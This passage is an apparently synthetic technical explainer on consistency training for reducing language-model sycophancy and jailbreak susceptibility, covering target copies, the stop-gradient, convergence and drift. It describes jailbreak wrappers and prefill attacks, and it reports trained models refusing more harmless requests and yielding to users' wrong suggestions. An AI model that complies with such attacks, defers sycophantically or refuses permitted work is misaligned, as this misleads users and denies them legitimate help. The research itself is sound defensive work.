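# Training a language model to match a frozen copy of itself: when it converges, oscillates or drifts

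## The loss, and where its target comes from

Consistency training fine-tunes a language model so that its answer stops depending on details of the prompt that should not matter. The training data are pairs of prompts. In an example from *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), the *clean prompt* is the question "What is 2+2?" with the options (A) 5 and (B) 4. The *perturbed prompt* adds a user's opinion before the same question: "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The opinion is wrong and gives no reason to change the answer, but language models often change it anyway, which researchers call sycophancy.

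A developer could try to train away the habit by writing correct answers to thousands of such prompts. Consistency training doesn't need these written answers. If the model already answers (B) on the clean prompt, (B) can serve as the training target on the perturbed one. This kind of target is called a *self-target*, and the weights that produce it are the *target copy* (called the teacher in work on distillation and the target network in reinforcement learning).

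The targets come from the model being trained or from a recent copy of it. The difficulty is that they may therefore change as the weights change, whereas the targets in ordinary supervised training are fixed. Whether training converges, oscillates or drifts depends largely on which copy supplies the targets.

### The loss

Written out, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde x)}\Big[\, d\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),\ \mathrm{sg}\, f_{\theta'}(x)\big)\Big].$$

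Here $x$ is a clean prompt, $\tilde x$ is its perturbed partner, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The weights in training are $\theta$, and the weights of the target copy are $\theta'$. The function $f$ gives the quantity measured from the model, such as its probabilities for (A) and (B). The distance $d$ is zero when the two measurements are equal and positive otherwise. The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient, which is explained with a worked example below.

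Africa and Mani (2026) define a more general loss in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. It is the expected distance between the outputs of $f_\theta$ on any two views of an input, with the same weights used for both. The version above treats one output as the prediction and the other as the target.

People use squared distance for $d$ when $f$ is a vector of activations, and usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence when $f$ is a probability distribution. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of two distributions, and its value depends on which distribution the average is taken over. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), averaging over the target's distribution pushes the trained model to cover every continuation that is likely under the target copy, while averaging over the model's own distribution lets it settle on one of them.

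Robert and Qader's review covers on-policy self-distillation, a related method that uses the same loss, and much of the 2026 evidence comes from work on that method. The target copy gets the problem plus something helpful, such as a worked solution, while the model in training gets only the problem. "On-policy" means that the two are compared on text the model in training has just generated. In the formula, $x$ then stands for the prompt that includes the help. The problem alone may not contain enough information for the model to match what the target copy does with the solution in view, in which case the loss has a floor above zero. A perturbed prompt, by contrast, contains the whole question, so nothing prevents the model from matching its clean answer exactly.

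### Outputs, sampled text, activations

The function $f$ can be one of three rather different things.

The loss can compare *output distributions*. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, about 150,000 of them for the Qwen3 models. The same text is run after both prompts, and the loss compares the two distributions at each position. Robert and Qader derive that a gradient step then raises the score of each token to which the target copy gives more probability than the model does, and lowers the others, in proportion to the difference. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) sample new text at every step from the model in training, on the perturbed prompt. Their target copy generates no text and only scores the model's, using the probabilities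 of the sampled tokens.

The target can be *sampled text*. The target copy responds to the clean prompt, and the model in training learns to produce that response after the perturbed prompt, by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This is bias-augmented consistency training. A sample carries less information than the distribution it came from. For example, a model that gives (B) a probability of 0.7 will still write (A) in some of its samples. However, the text can be saved to a file, and no gradient can flow back through it.

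The target can also be the model's *internal activations*. Activation consistency training matches the vectors passed between layers as the model processes the prompt. Because the two prompts differ in length, the method needs a rule for which positions to compare. Irpan and colleagues compare only the run of tokens that both prompts share at the end. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds two more possible targets, the hidden states inside each layer's feed-forward block and the attention weights. Matching activations constrains how the model processes the prompt without constraining how it words the answer.

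### What the stop-gradient removes

A gradient step computes how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. When $\theta'$ is the same as $\theta$, the loss depends on the weights twice, once through the prediction and once through the target. The stop-gradient makes the gradient calculation ignore the second dependence. In JAX, a Python library for machine learning, `stop_gradient` returns its input unchanged, but differentiation treats the result as a constant. For example, applying it to $x^2$ at $x = 3$ still gives 9, but the gradient becomes 0 instead of 6.

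We can see why this matters in a model with a single weight. Let $f$ be the log-odds of the right answer against the one the user suggested, so positive values favour the right answer. Let $f_\theta(\tilde x) = a\theta$ and $f_{\theta'}(x) = b\theta'$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, so the user's opinion halves the log-odds when the weights are equal. Let $d$ be half the squared difference between the two log-odds, let the learning rate be $\eta = 0.1$, and start from $\theta = \theta' = 1$. The log-odds are then 1 for the perturbed prompt and 2 for the clean one, and the loss is 0.5.

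With the stop-gradient, the gradient is $a(a\theta - b\theta') = 1 \times (1 - 2) = -1$, and the step raises $\theta$ to 1.1, which improves the perturbed answer. Without the stop-gradient, the gradient is $(a-b)(a\theta - b\theta) = (-1)\times(-1) = 1$, and the step lowers $\theta$ to 0.9. Both steps narrow the gap, but the second does so by making the clean answer worse, which is the opposite of what the developer wanted.

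The stop-gradient does not change the value of the loss. It changes the direction of the update, but only because the matching runs one way. Chen and He (2020) point out in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, a study of image models, that if each side serves in turn as the target for the other, and both pass through the same network with nothing added to either side, the two stop-gradient updates sum to the ordinary gradient up to a scale factor.

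An update of this kind, which follows the gradient only through the prediction, is a *semi-gradient*. A small enough gradient step always reduces a fixed loss, but a semi-gradient step towards a moving target is not guaranteed to. The best-known case is temporal-difference learning, where a reinforcement-learning agent adjusts its estimate for one state towards its own estimate for the next. JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* works through this case and notes that the update "is not the gradient of any loss function."

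### Three choices of target copy

*Train Ahead, Distill Back* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists the targets commonly used for self-distillation: a frozen copy of the initial model (a fixed target), the current model itself (a live target), and a moving average of the model's past weights (a delayed target). Bias-augmented consistency training uses a fixed target. Prompt-Invariant RLVR, introduced in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), uses a live one. It trains models that answer questions about images, and adds to the reward-based loss a penalty for answering differently when the instruction shifts slightly. Self-distillation policy optimization, which Robert and Qader describe, uses a delayed target, and gives the target copy feedback such as the error message from a failed program.

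| Target | Weights $\theta'$ | A method that uses it | What training recomputes, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $\theta_0$, the starting weights | Bias-augmented consistency training (Irpan and colleagues) | Nothing: the starting model answers each clean prompt once, before training |
| Live | $\theta$, the current weights | Prompt-Invariant RLVR (Tang and colleagues) | The clean-prompt probabilities, at every step, from the newest weights |
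| Delayed | An older or averaged $\theta$ | Self-distillation policy optimization (Robert and Qader) | The target copy's scores at every step, and its weights by a small fraction of the way towards $\theta$ |

A target is "fixed" if the weights that produce it stay the same, even when the text changes. Han and colleagues and Gautam and colleagues both use fixed targets in this sense. Han and colleagues freeze the target copy for the whole run and use it to score new text at every step. Gautam and colleagues also recompute their targets during training. They train a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) on top of the original ones and switch the adapter off for the clean prompt, which gives back the starting model without a second copy in memory.

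Delayed targets come in two forms, which *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) compares. In one, the target stays frozen for $M$ steps and then copies the current weights all at once. In the other, it moves a little at every step, $\theta' \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\theta' + \alpha\theta$, with $\alpha$ around 0.05. At the extremes of these rules, the target is either live ($M = 1$ or $\alpha = 1$) or fixed ($\alpha = 0$, or an $M$ longer than the run).

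(Zhang and colleagues themselves propose a copy from the future: they train ahead for a while, keep the result as teacher, and restart the student from the beginning. From the restarted student's side this is a target that does not move, though it is not the starting model.)

At the first step the choice makes no difference, because all the copies are still identical. It shows once the step is over. Here is the one-weight model after its first step, with the case of a live target and no stop-gradient added for comparison:

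| Target | New $\theta$ | Perturbed answer $f_\theta(\tilde x)$ | Target $f_{\theta'}(x)$ | Current clean answer $f_\theta(x)$ | Loss (was 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.405 |
| Delayed, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.01 | 2.2 | 0.414 |
| Live | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.605 |
| Live, no stop-gradient | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.405 |

The live target has moved further than the answer being trained to match it, so the loss has risen after a step meant to lower it.

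### What an engineer would see in the logs

To tell the possible outcomes apart, one needs the model's answers, collected at regular intervals, to a held-out set of clean and perturbed prompts, as well as the loss curve and the starting model's answers for comparison.

*Convergence* means that the loss levels off and the held-out answers, both clean and perturbed, stop changing while the learning rate is still large enough to change them. The last condition is needed because many training schedules lower the learning rate almost to zero at the end, which flattens every curve whatever state the model is in.

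*Oscillation* means that the loss or the answers keep swinging up and down around some level. Random variation between batches also makes a curve jitter, but this jitter is irregular and shrinks when one averages over more data. *Divergence* means that the loss or the size of the outputs grows without limit until the run breaks down.

In *collapse*, the loss is close to its minimum, but the outputs no longer depend usefully on the input. Chen and He detect it by scaling every output vector to length 1 and measuring the standard deviation of each component across images. The standard deviation is 0 if all the outputs are the same and about $1/\sqrt{d}$ if they spread evenly in $d$ dimensions, or 0.022 for their 2,048. For a language model, a rough equivalent is to check whether the answers to different questions still differ. A sudden loss of the ability to do the task also counts as collapse,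 but accuracy alone is a poor detector because, as Chen and He note, a diverging model can score at chance too.

Robert and Qader use the word more broadly, to mean a narrowing of the ways a model can solve a given problem. They look for a model that succeeds more often on a single try while its chance of succeeding at least once in many tries stalls or falls. Such a model can still answer different questions differently, so this condition is milder than the one Chen and He describe, and a test for one can miss the other.

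*Drift* is slow movement in a quantity that the loss does not constrain. The loss stays low and stable while that quantity keeps moving in one direction. The quantity might be the distance between the model's clean answers and the starting model's, or the average response length, which *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) tracks.

### Why a falling loss does not settle the matter

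The loss measures the gap between the clean and perturbed answers, so it can fall when either answer moves. In the table above, the fixed target and the run without a stop-gradient both end at a loss of 0.405. With the fixed target, the perturbed answer has moved towards a good clean answer, but without the stop-gradient, the clean answer has moved towards a bad perturbed one. The loss alone doesn't distinguish these outcomes. A live target with a stop-gradient has a similar problem. The step ignores the target's dependence on the weights, but the target still moves because both prompts run through the same weights.

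In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every prompt, so $f_\theta$ is constant. The clean and perturbed answers then agree on every pair, and a live target gives a loss of exactly zero. (In the one-weight model this is $\theta = 0$, where the log-odds are zero on both prompts.) The update is also zero, so a model that reaches this point stays there. A delayed target gives the same result once the target copy has caught up. A fixed target does not, because the starting model's answers differ from question to question and a constant cannot match them all.

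A real model can reach this constant-answer solution. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained a model only for agreement between two phrasings of yes-or-no questions about medical images, and it ended up answering "Yes" to all of them. Their loss was symmetric and had no stop-gradient, though, so the result doesn't show whether the one-sided loss would lead to the same solution.

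A fixed target rules out the constant answer and ensures that a lower loss means the model's answers to perturbed prompts are closer to the starting model's answers to clean ones. The loss does not measure whether those target answers were right, and Africa and Mani stress that a model can be consistently sycophantic as easily as consistently helpful. It also does not measure what the trained model now does on clean prompts, because $f_\theta(x)$ does not appear in it. In the one-weight model, $f_\theta(x)$ went from 2 to 2.2 in a single step while the target did not change.

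## Targets from the starting model: consistency training in practice

If the target copy keeps the starting weights ($\theta' = \theta_0$), the target for each clean prompt stays the same for the whole run. Training is then ordinary supervised learning with labels from a model. The stop-gradient makes no difference because the target doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so the semi-gradient is the gradient of a fixed loss.

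In the one-weight model, the target stays at $b\theta_0 = 2$, and each step multiplies the distance to it by $1 - \eta a^2 = 0.9$. After $k$ steps the perturbed answer is $2 - 0.9^k$:

| Step | Perturbed answer | Target | Current clean answer | Gap between the two current answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.405 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2 | 3.30 | 1.65 | 0.061 |
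| 50 | 1.99 | 2 | 3.99 | 1.99 | 0.00001 |

The run converges for any learning rate below $2/a^2 = 2$. At exactly 2 the weight jumps between 1 and 3 forever, and above 2 the jumps grow. So training toward a fixed target can still oscillate or diverge, but a small enough learning rate prevents both. The loss of a real network is more complicated than this parabola, and training may stop at a poor local minimum. But small enough gradient steps keep lowering the loss, and it cannot fall below zero, so apart from jitter between batches the loss must level off.

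### The clean answers are free to move

By step 50, training has moved the perturbed answer to where the clean answer started, but the clean answer has moved from 2 to almost 4. The model's two current answers are now further apart than at the start, even though the loss is practically zero. The loss doesn't penalize this gap because it doesn't include the current clean answer.

For a small step, the clean answer changes by about

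$$\Delta f_\theta(x) \approx \eta\,\big(f_{\theta_0}(x) - f_\theta(\tilde x)\big)\;\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(\tilde x).$$

The last factor, a dot product of two gradients, is large when both answers depend on the same weights in the same way. At the first step above, the formula gives $0.1 \times 1 \times (2 \times 1) = 0.2$, the rise from 2 to 2.2. In a language model, the clean and perturbed prompts share most of their text, so their gradients should overlap considerably too.

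A model with a single weight exaggerates the problem, because every correction has to change that weight. Suppose we add a second weight $\phi$ that responds only to the user's opinion, so that $f(\tilde x) = a\theta + c\phi$ with $c = 2$, starting from $\phi = 0$. Gradient descent then ends at $\theta = 1.2$ and $\phi = 0.4$. The perturbed answer is again 2, but the clean answer has risen only to 2.4. In a real model, we would have to measure how much of the correction goes to weights like $\phi$.

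### Targets sampled once

The simplest method of this kind is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which trains on the starting model's saved answers to clean prompts. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced it, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The starting model answered half of the clean questions with step-by-step reasoning and half without. Each perturbed question included a user's opinion that favoured a randomly chosen option.

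Because the choice is random, the user is sometimes right. If the user were always wrong, a model could lower the loss by learning to avoid whatever the user suggests, which would be a new bias. Irpan et al. and Han et al. suggest only wrong answers, both in training and in their sycophancy tests, so a lower rate of agreement in their results may partly reflect this avoidance.

How the starting model samples its answers also affects where training converges. If it gives (B) a probability of 0.7 and the samples follow that probability, as in Chua and colleagues' work, the best fit to many samples is also 0.7. Han and colleagues' offline baseline instead saves the single most likely response, so the best fit gives that response a probability of 1. Irpan and colleagues noticed that their BCT-trained model refused jailbreaks more tersely and with less explanation, and they suspect that training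 on specific tokens makes the output less varied.

Chua and colleagues measure success by how much more often the model picks a particular wrong option when something in the prompt favours it. Training against bias from user suggestions cut this excess from 23 percentage points to 3 on new tasks. In a control model, trained on clean prompts paired with the starting model's own answers to them, it fell to 16. So some of the improvement comes from further fine-tuning on the model's own output, but most of it depends on the perturbed prompts. Across eight kinds of bias absent from training, the average excess fell from 43 points to 27, compared with 38 for the control. Preference for an answer because of its position in a list, one of the eight, hardly changed. A list always has an order, so no clean prompt exists for this bias.

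Irpan and colleagues apply the same recipe to jailbreaks, in which a role-play or similar wrapper gets a model to answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. The clean prompt is the request without the wrapper. They train for one epoch. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

The training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, whose prompts look harmful but are not, the share that Gemini answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9%. On a similar set from WildJailbreak, it fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The sets have only 86 and 105 prompts, and the confidence intervals before and after training overlap for XSTest but not for WildJailbreak. Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models, had smaller drops. Its jailbreak success rate fell from 76.4% to 11.0%, while the share of harmless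 prompts it answered stayed at 93.0% on XSTest and fell from 97.1% to 89.4% on the WildJailbreak set.

Irpan and colleagues attribute part of Gemini's loss to how they chose among training runs, and expect that mixing in harmless requests would fix the rest. Their data filter probably also contributed. They kept only pairs in which the starting model refused the bare request and answered the wrapped one, so every target is a refusal. A model that refuses everything fits these targets almost perfectly, because fixed targets rule out a constant answer only if they differ from one another.

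Supervised training also reproduces defects in the saved text. When Han and colleagues first built an offline data set for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, some responses hit the length limit before the model had finished reasoning. Their software saved these responses as final answers and left the reasoning field empty. The model learned from them to skip its reasoning, and its performance collapsed even though the targets stayed fixed during training. Removing the faulty examples cut the set from 14,222 pairs to 12,266. Training would preserve misbehaviour in the starting model's answers in the same way.

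### A frozen teacher that scores new text

In BCT the model learns to continue text that the starting model wrote, whereas in use it has to continue its own. The on-policy consistency training of Han and colleagues removes this mismatch, because the frozen starting model scores responses $y$ that the model in training has just written. For every token $y_t$ of a response, the method computes

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde x) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

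where $\pi$ is the probability that a model gives to a token and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. The update makes tokens with a positive $\delta_t$ less likely and tokens with a negative one more likely.

Suppose the response is a single token, (A) or (B), and the log-odds of the right answer (B) are those of the one-weight model at the start, which are 1 on the perturbed prompt and 2 on the clean one. The model in training then gives (B) a probability of 0.731, and the frozen copy gives it 0.881. If the model in training writes (B), $\delta = \log(0.731/0.881) = -0.19$. If it writes (A), $\delta = \log(0.269/0.119) = 0.81$. The average of $\delta$ over its own samples, called the reverse KL divergence, is $0.731 \times (-0.19) + 0.269 \times 0.81 \approx 0.08$.

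For longer responses, the expected sum of the $\delta_t$ is also a fixed function of $\theta$ with a minimum of zero, even though the text changes throughout the run. The convergence argument therefore still applies, with extra noise from the sampling. It applies only approximately to the actual sycophancy runs, because their discount factor of 0.9 gives little weight to a token's effect on much later text.

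Han and colleagues trained three models with reasoning switched on, using exam questions with a user's opinion added. The offline column in the table is their version of BCT.

| Model | Picks the user's wrong answer (%): before | Offline | On-policy | Same answer to both prompts (%): before | Offline | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 | 12.9 | 8.6 | 84.3 | 84.6 | 89.5 |
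| Nemotron-30B | 18.8 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 78.4 | 86.0 | 86.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 90.3 |

On-policy training reduced sycophancy more on all three. The last three columns compare the *current* model's answers to the two prompts, which the loss does not do. Offline training made Qwen3-8B less sycophantic but hardly raised the share of questions on which the two answers agreed. Changes in some of the clean answers could explain this, but so could a change in how the model errs on perturbed prompts.

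The two methods differed more in what they did to other abilities, especially after jailbreak training. GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science, MATH-500 tests mathematics, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions:

| Model | Test | Before (%) | Offline (%) | On-policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | IFEval | 84.3 | 45.3 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 57.1 | 16.7 | 37.9 |
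| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 80.8 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPQA-Diamond | 62.6 | 3.5 | 57.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 90.6 | 6.8 | 88.4 |

The paper's title describes the capability degradation as "minimal", which is fair for gpt-oss-20b on these two tests but not for Qwen3-8B, which lost about 20 points on each even with on-policy training. Using a frozen teacher to score fresh text evidently does not prevent damage to answers outside the training data.

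I would also not put the whole difference between the columns down to who wrote the text.

The offline jailbreak runs used a learning rate ten times higher than the on-policy ones and made five to nine passes over only 100 harmful requests. Irpan and colleagues made a single pass over roughly ten times as many pairs and saw no such collapse from BCT. On-policy training is slower. Three on-policy sycophancy runs took about 48 hours, while six offline runs took about 2.5 hours, including data generation.

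### Matching activations

For activation consistency training (ACT), the loss of Irpan and colleagues is, in the notation used here,

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde x) - \mathrm{sg}\,h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the vector at token position $t$ after layer $l$, and the average runs over all layers and all matching positions. It covers only the prompt, so the model never trains on a response.

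To test the idea before training anything, Irpan and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on a perturbed prompt and replaced its activations at every layer and prompt position with those from the clean prompt. The model then resisted the user's suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the activations at only one layer raised the rate to 65%.

Training at every position, however, "led to divergent behavior". Irpan and colleagues give no loss curve or cause, so it is unclear whether the loss grew or the outputs broke down. One plausible cause is that matching prompts of different lengths position by position can pair a word in the user's opinion with an unrelated word in the question. The model cannot make these activations equal without losing the difference between the words, and trying to do so would produce large gradients throughout the run.

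Restricting the loss to the tokens that both prompts share at the end made training more stable. These tokens exclude the user's opinion, but the opinion still affects their activations, and training should remove that effect. The restriction can leave few tokens to compare when a jailbreak adds text at the end of the request, although ACT still weakened these attacks. Irpan and colleagues also multiply the loss by $10^{-4}$, because even small activation gradients can change behaviour a lot.

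On sycophancy, ACT and BCT did about equally well. Gemma 3 27B resisted wrong suggestions 67.8% of the time before training, 80.1% after ACT and 79.5% after BCT. On jailbreaks, ACT was much weaker than BCT but caused fewer refusals of benign requests. After ACT, 52.2% of the ClearHarm attacks still succeeded against Gemini, and it answered 95.2% of the benign WildJailbreak requests.

For their MLP variant, which matches feed-forward hidden states ($\tilde m$ on the perturbed prompt and $m$ on the clean one), Gautam and colleagues use the cosine distance:

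$$1 - \frac{\tilde m \cdot m}{\|\tilde m\|\,\|m\|}.$$

Their attention variant compares the weights each attention head gives to earlier tokens. These weights form a probability distribution, and the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint.

In both variants, after the clean pass with the adapter off, each training step runs the perturbed prompt with the adapter on. It then aligns the tokens that the two prompts share, averages the distance over layers and updates the adapter. The adapter changes only the attention weights, so in the MLP variant the feed-forward blocks stay frozen and training has to change what attention feeds into them.

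The choice of loss affects stability even though the target is fixed. Gautam and colleagues tried seven losses for the attention variant. The squared-error losses reached values in the hundreds, while those based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence stayed near 0.01. A loss on the attention output vectors was the least stable and grew exponentially in later layers.

In Gautam and colleagues' experiments, the attention variant left 2% of the original bias towards suggested answers on held-out prompts, averaged over five models. ACT left 4%, the MLP variant 19% and BCT 78%. Chua and colleagues report a much lower figure for BCT, 14%. Gautam and colleagues trained small adapters for only one pass over 4,000 prompts, so their BCT training may have stopped well before convergence.

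Reducing the output-matching loss does not reliably reduce the activation-matching loss, or vice versa. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses on Gemma 3 4B and found that BCT *increased* the activation distance while lowering its own loss, and that ACT barely changed the BCT loss. Gautam and colleagues repeated the test with four losses and found that the three internal ones fell together, but BCT did not reduce them in the same way. Many internal states can produce the same words, so a loss on the words does not stop the activations from drifting. Since the ACT loss measures distance from the *starting* model's activations, its rise under BCT may reflect a general move away from the starting weights rather than a larger difference in how the current model processes the two prompts.

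### When the clean prompt offers nothing to match

Activation methods rely on the cue changing how the model processes tokens that both prompts share. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's response, such as "Yes, absolutely", and lets the model continue. A language model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so these words don't change any activations in the prompt, which comes before them. A loss on those activations therefore starts at zero, with a zero gradient.

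Gautam and colleagues measured how much such prefills raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B (percentage points) | Gemma 3 27B (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 36 |
| ACT | 50 | 80 |
| Attention variant | 46 | 36 |
| BCT | 0 | 0 |

BCT works here because it compares outputs inside the prefilled text, where the attack has its effect. A small supervised loss on ready-made refusals also helped. Gautam and colleagues added it to keep the model from learning to comply everywhere. The 80 for ACT on Gemma is hard to explain, because training would not have changed the model if the loss had stayed at zero. On Llama, the ACT run also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 59.4% to 50.6%. Something other than the intended signal must have changed the weights, and Gautam and colleagues don't identify it.

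After a user rejects its answers many times in a row, Gemma 3 27B begins to produce text that reads as distressed. Gautam and colleagues had a neutral user reject 20 answers and another model rate the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. On mathematical puzzles, the average rating fell from 4.50 before training to 0.54 after BCT, but rose to 5.31 after ACT, 5.87 after the MLP variant and 6.11 after the attention variant.

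They trace the failure to the clean prompt, which contains only the original question. The perturbed prompt is a long conversation, and the activation losses covered the question, the model's latest answer and the latest rejection. The last two have no counterpart in the clean prompt, so many different activations could satisfy the loss without making the model calmer. The loss curves looked normal, but training had converged to a solution that lacked the desired behaviour.

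The evidence that activation matching itself made the model worse is weaker. On open-ended requests, the share of highly distressed final responses rose from 62.4% to between 84.8% and 89.6% with the three activation methods, but ordinary instruction tuning, with no consistency loss, also raised it to 78.4%. BCT also had an advantage, because a second model rewrote some of its calm targets. There is good evidence for the narrower conclusion in Gautam and colleagues' conference abstract that consistency helps when what is matched fits the structure of the failure.

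### Clean accuracy as a measure of drift

Researchers usually test the trained model on clean multiple-choice questions to see whether its clean answers have changed. The table gives examples from sycophancy training, including the largest changes in each direction among the 20 model-method combinations that Gautam and colleagues tested.

| Study | Model | Training | Accuracy before (%) | After (%) |
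|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | BCT | 62.9 | 61.5 |
| Irpan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | BCT | 90.3 | 89.1 |
| Irpan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | ACT | 90.3 | 87.8 |
| Irpan and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | BCT | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| Irpan and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | ACT | 81.4 | 83.3 |
| Gautam and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | BCT | 58.4 | 56.9 |
| Gautam and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Attention variant | 66.4 | 68.0 |

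The changes are small, with some increases and some decreases. Han and colleagues likewise found clean accuracy essentially unchanged after on-policy sycophancy training. In the study by Chua and colleagues, the control model ended at 61.1%, slightly below the BCT model, so the small loss there seems to come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the perturbed prompts.

Self-targets probably help keep these numbers stable, because training on the perturbed prompt tends to pull the clean answer towards something the model already said. Irpan and colleagues also trained Gemini on GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to the same kind of question. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a much older and weaker model, and Gemini's clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. Targets from another model can evidently move the clean answers a long way.

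But accuracy is a blunt measure of drift. In the one-weight model, the clean log-odds doubled from 2 to 4, which takes the probability of the right answer from 0.88 to 0.98. A test that records only the top choice would show no change at all. Nor does accuracy on exam questions cover other kinds of prompt, where several tests did find changes:

- Chua and colleagues gave their model tasks that require it to repeat a user's mistake, and accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%.
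- In the same study, answers to ten paraphrases of a question became slightly *less* consistent, with the entropy rising from 1.01 to 1.10 bits. The control model changed by the same amount.
- Gautam and colleagues trained a model not to adopt a persona from biographical facts in the prompt. With the MLP variant, its alignment score on prompts about harmless figures such as Ada Lovelace fell from 90 to 60 out of 100, while BCT raised it to 100.

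Training on the starting model's answers to ordinary instructions can limit some of this drift. Chua and colleagues mixed 10,000 such examples with their 10,000 consistency pairs, and the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following, rose from 8.35 to 8.41. It fell to 8.25 when they left those examples out. Adding instruction data did little to weaken the reduction in bias. When consistency pairs made up only 2% of 100,000 examples, the model still lost about a third of its bias on types held out of training, nearly as much as in the main experiment.

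Gautam and colleagues found the opposite with the attention variant. They alternated its loss with a KL penalty that keeps the model's output on general text close to the starting model's. Even at a ratio of 0.1, the remaining bias on held-out prompts rose from 2.3 to 10.2 percentage points, and at a ratio of 10 it reached 27.9. The two-weight model allows for either result. Such a penalty doesn't prevent the correction if the model has weights like $\phi$ that can absorb it, since $\theta = 1$ and $\phi = 0.5$ give an answer of 2 on both prompts. If the correction has to go through $\theta$ alone, holding the clean answer at 2 also holds the perturbed answer at 1.

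## Targets from the current model: how training can shrink, grow or circle

With a live target ($\theta' = \theta$), the first step in the one-weight model raised the loss, because the target moved further than the perturbed answer. Over many steps, this kind of update can converge, or it can make the answers grow without limit, shrink to zero or go round in circles. The outcome depends on how the clean and perturbed prompts share the model's weights.

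Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied this kind of update since the late 1980s, under the name of temporal-difference (TD) learning.

### Temporal-difference learning

A reinforcement-learning agent moves through a series of states and collects rewards. To choose well, it needs to estimate each state's value, which is the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. TD learning, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988, adjusts each estimate using the one that follows, instead of waiting until the end to compare it with the actual rewards. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.6, and one move later at 0.7. The program raises the earlier estimate a little towards the later one, which is based on more information.

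Let $v_\theta(s)$ be the estimated value of state $s$, let $r$ be the reward for moving from $s$ to the next state $s'$, and let the discount $\gamma$ be a number between 0 and 1. The update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(r + \gamma\, v_\theta(s') - v_\theta(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta v_\theta(s).$$

This is a semi-gradient, with $v_\theta(s)$ as the prediction and $r + \gamma v_\theta(s')$ as the target. Now put the perturbed prompt in the place of $s$ and the clean prompt in the place of $s'$, and set $r = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$:

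$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(f_\theta(x) - f_\theta(\tilde x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(\tilde x).$$

This is consistency training with a live target and half the squared distance as the loss. So the mathematics of TD learning applies here, except where it relies on rewards or a discount below 1.

In *TD Convergence*, Asadi, Sabach and colleagues (2023) describe TD learning as minimising a function $H(\theta', \theta)$ of two sets of weights. Each step holds $\theta'$ fixed, adjusts $\theta$ to lower $H$, and then copies the result into $\theta'$. Copying changes how $H$ depends on $\theta$, so $H$ can end higher than it began even if every adjustment to $\theta$ lowers it.

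### One weight: growth and shrinkage

In the one-weight model, the perturbed answer is $a\theta$ and the clean answer is $b\theta$. With a live target, each step multiplies the weight by a constant:

$$\theta \leftarrow \big[1 - \eta\,a(a-b)\big]\,\theta.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the values used so far ($a = 1$, $b = 2$) give a factor of 1.1. If we swap them, so that the cue doubles the log-odds instead of halving them, the factor is 0.8.

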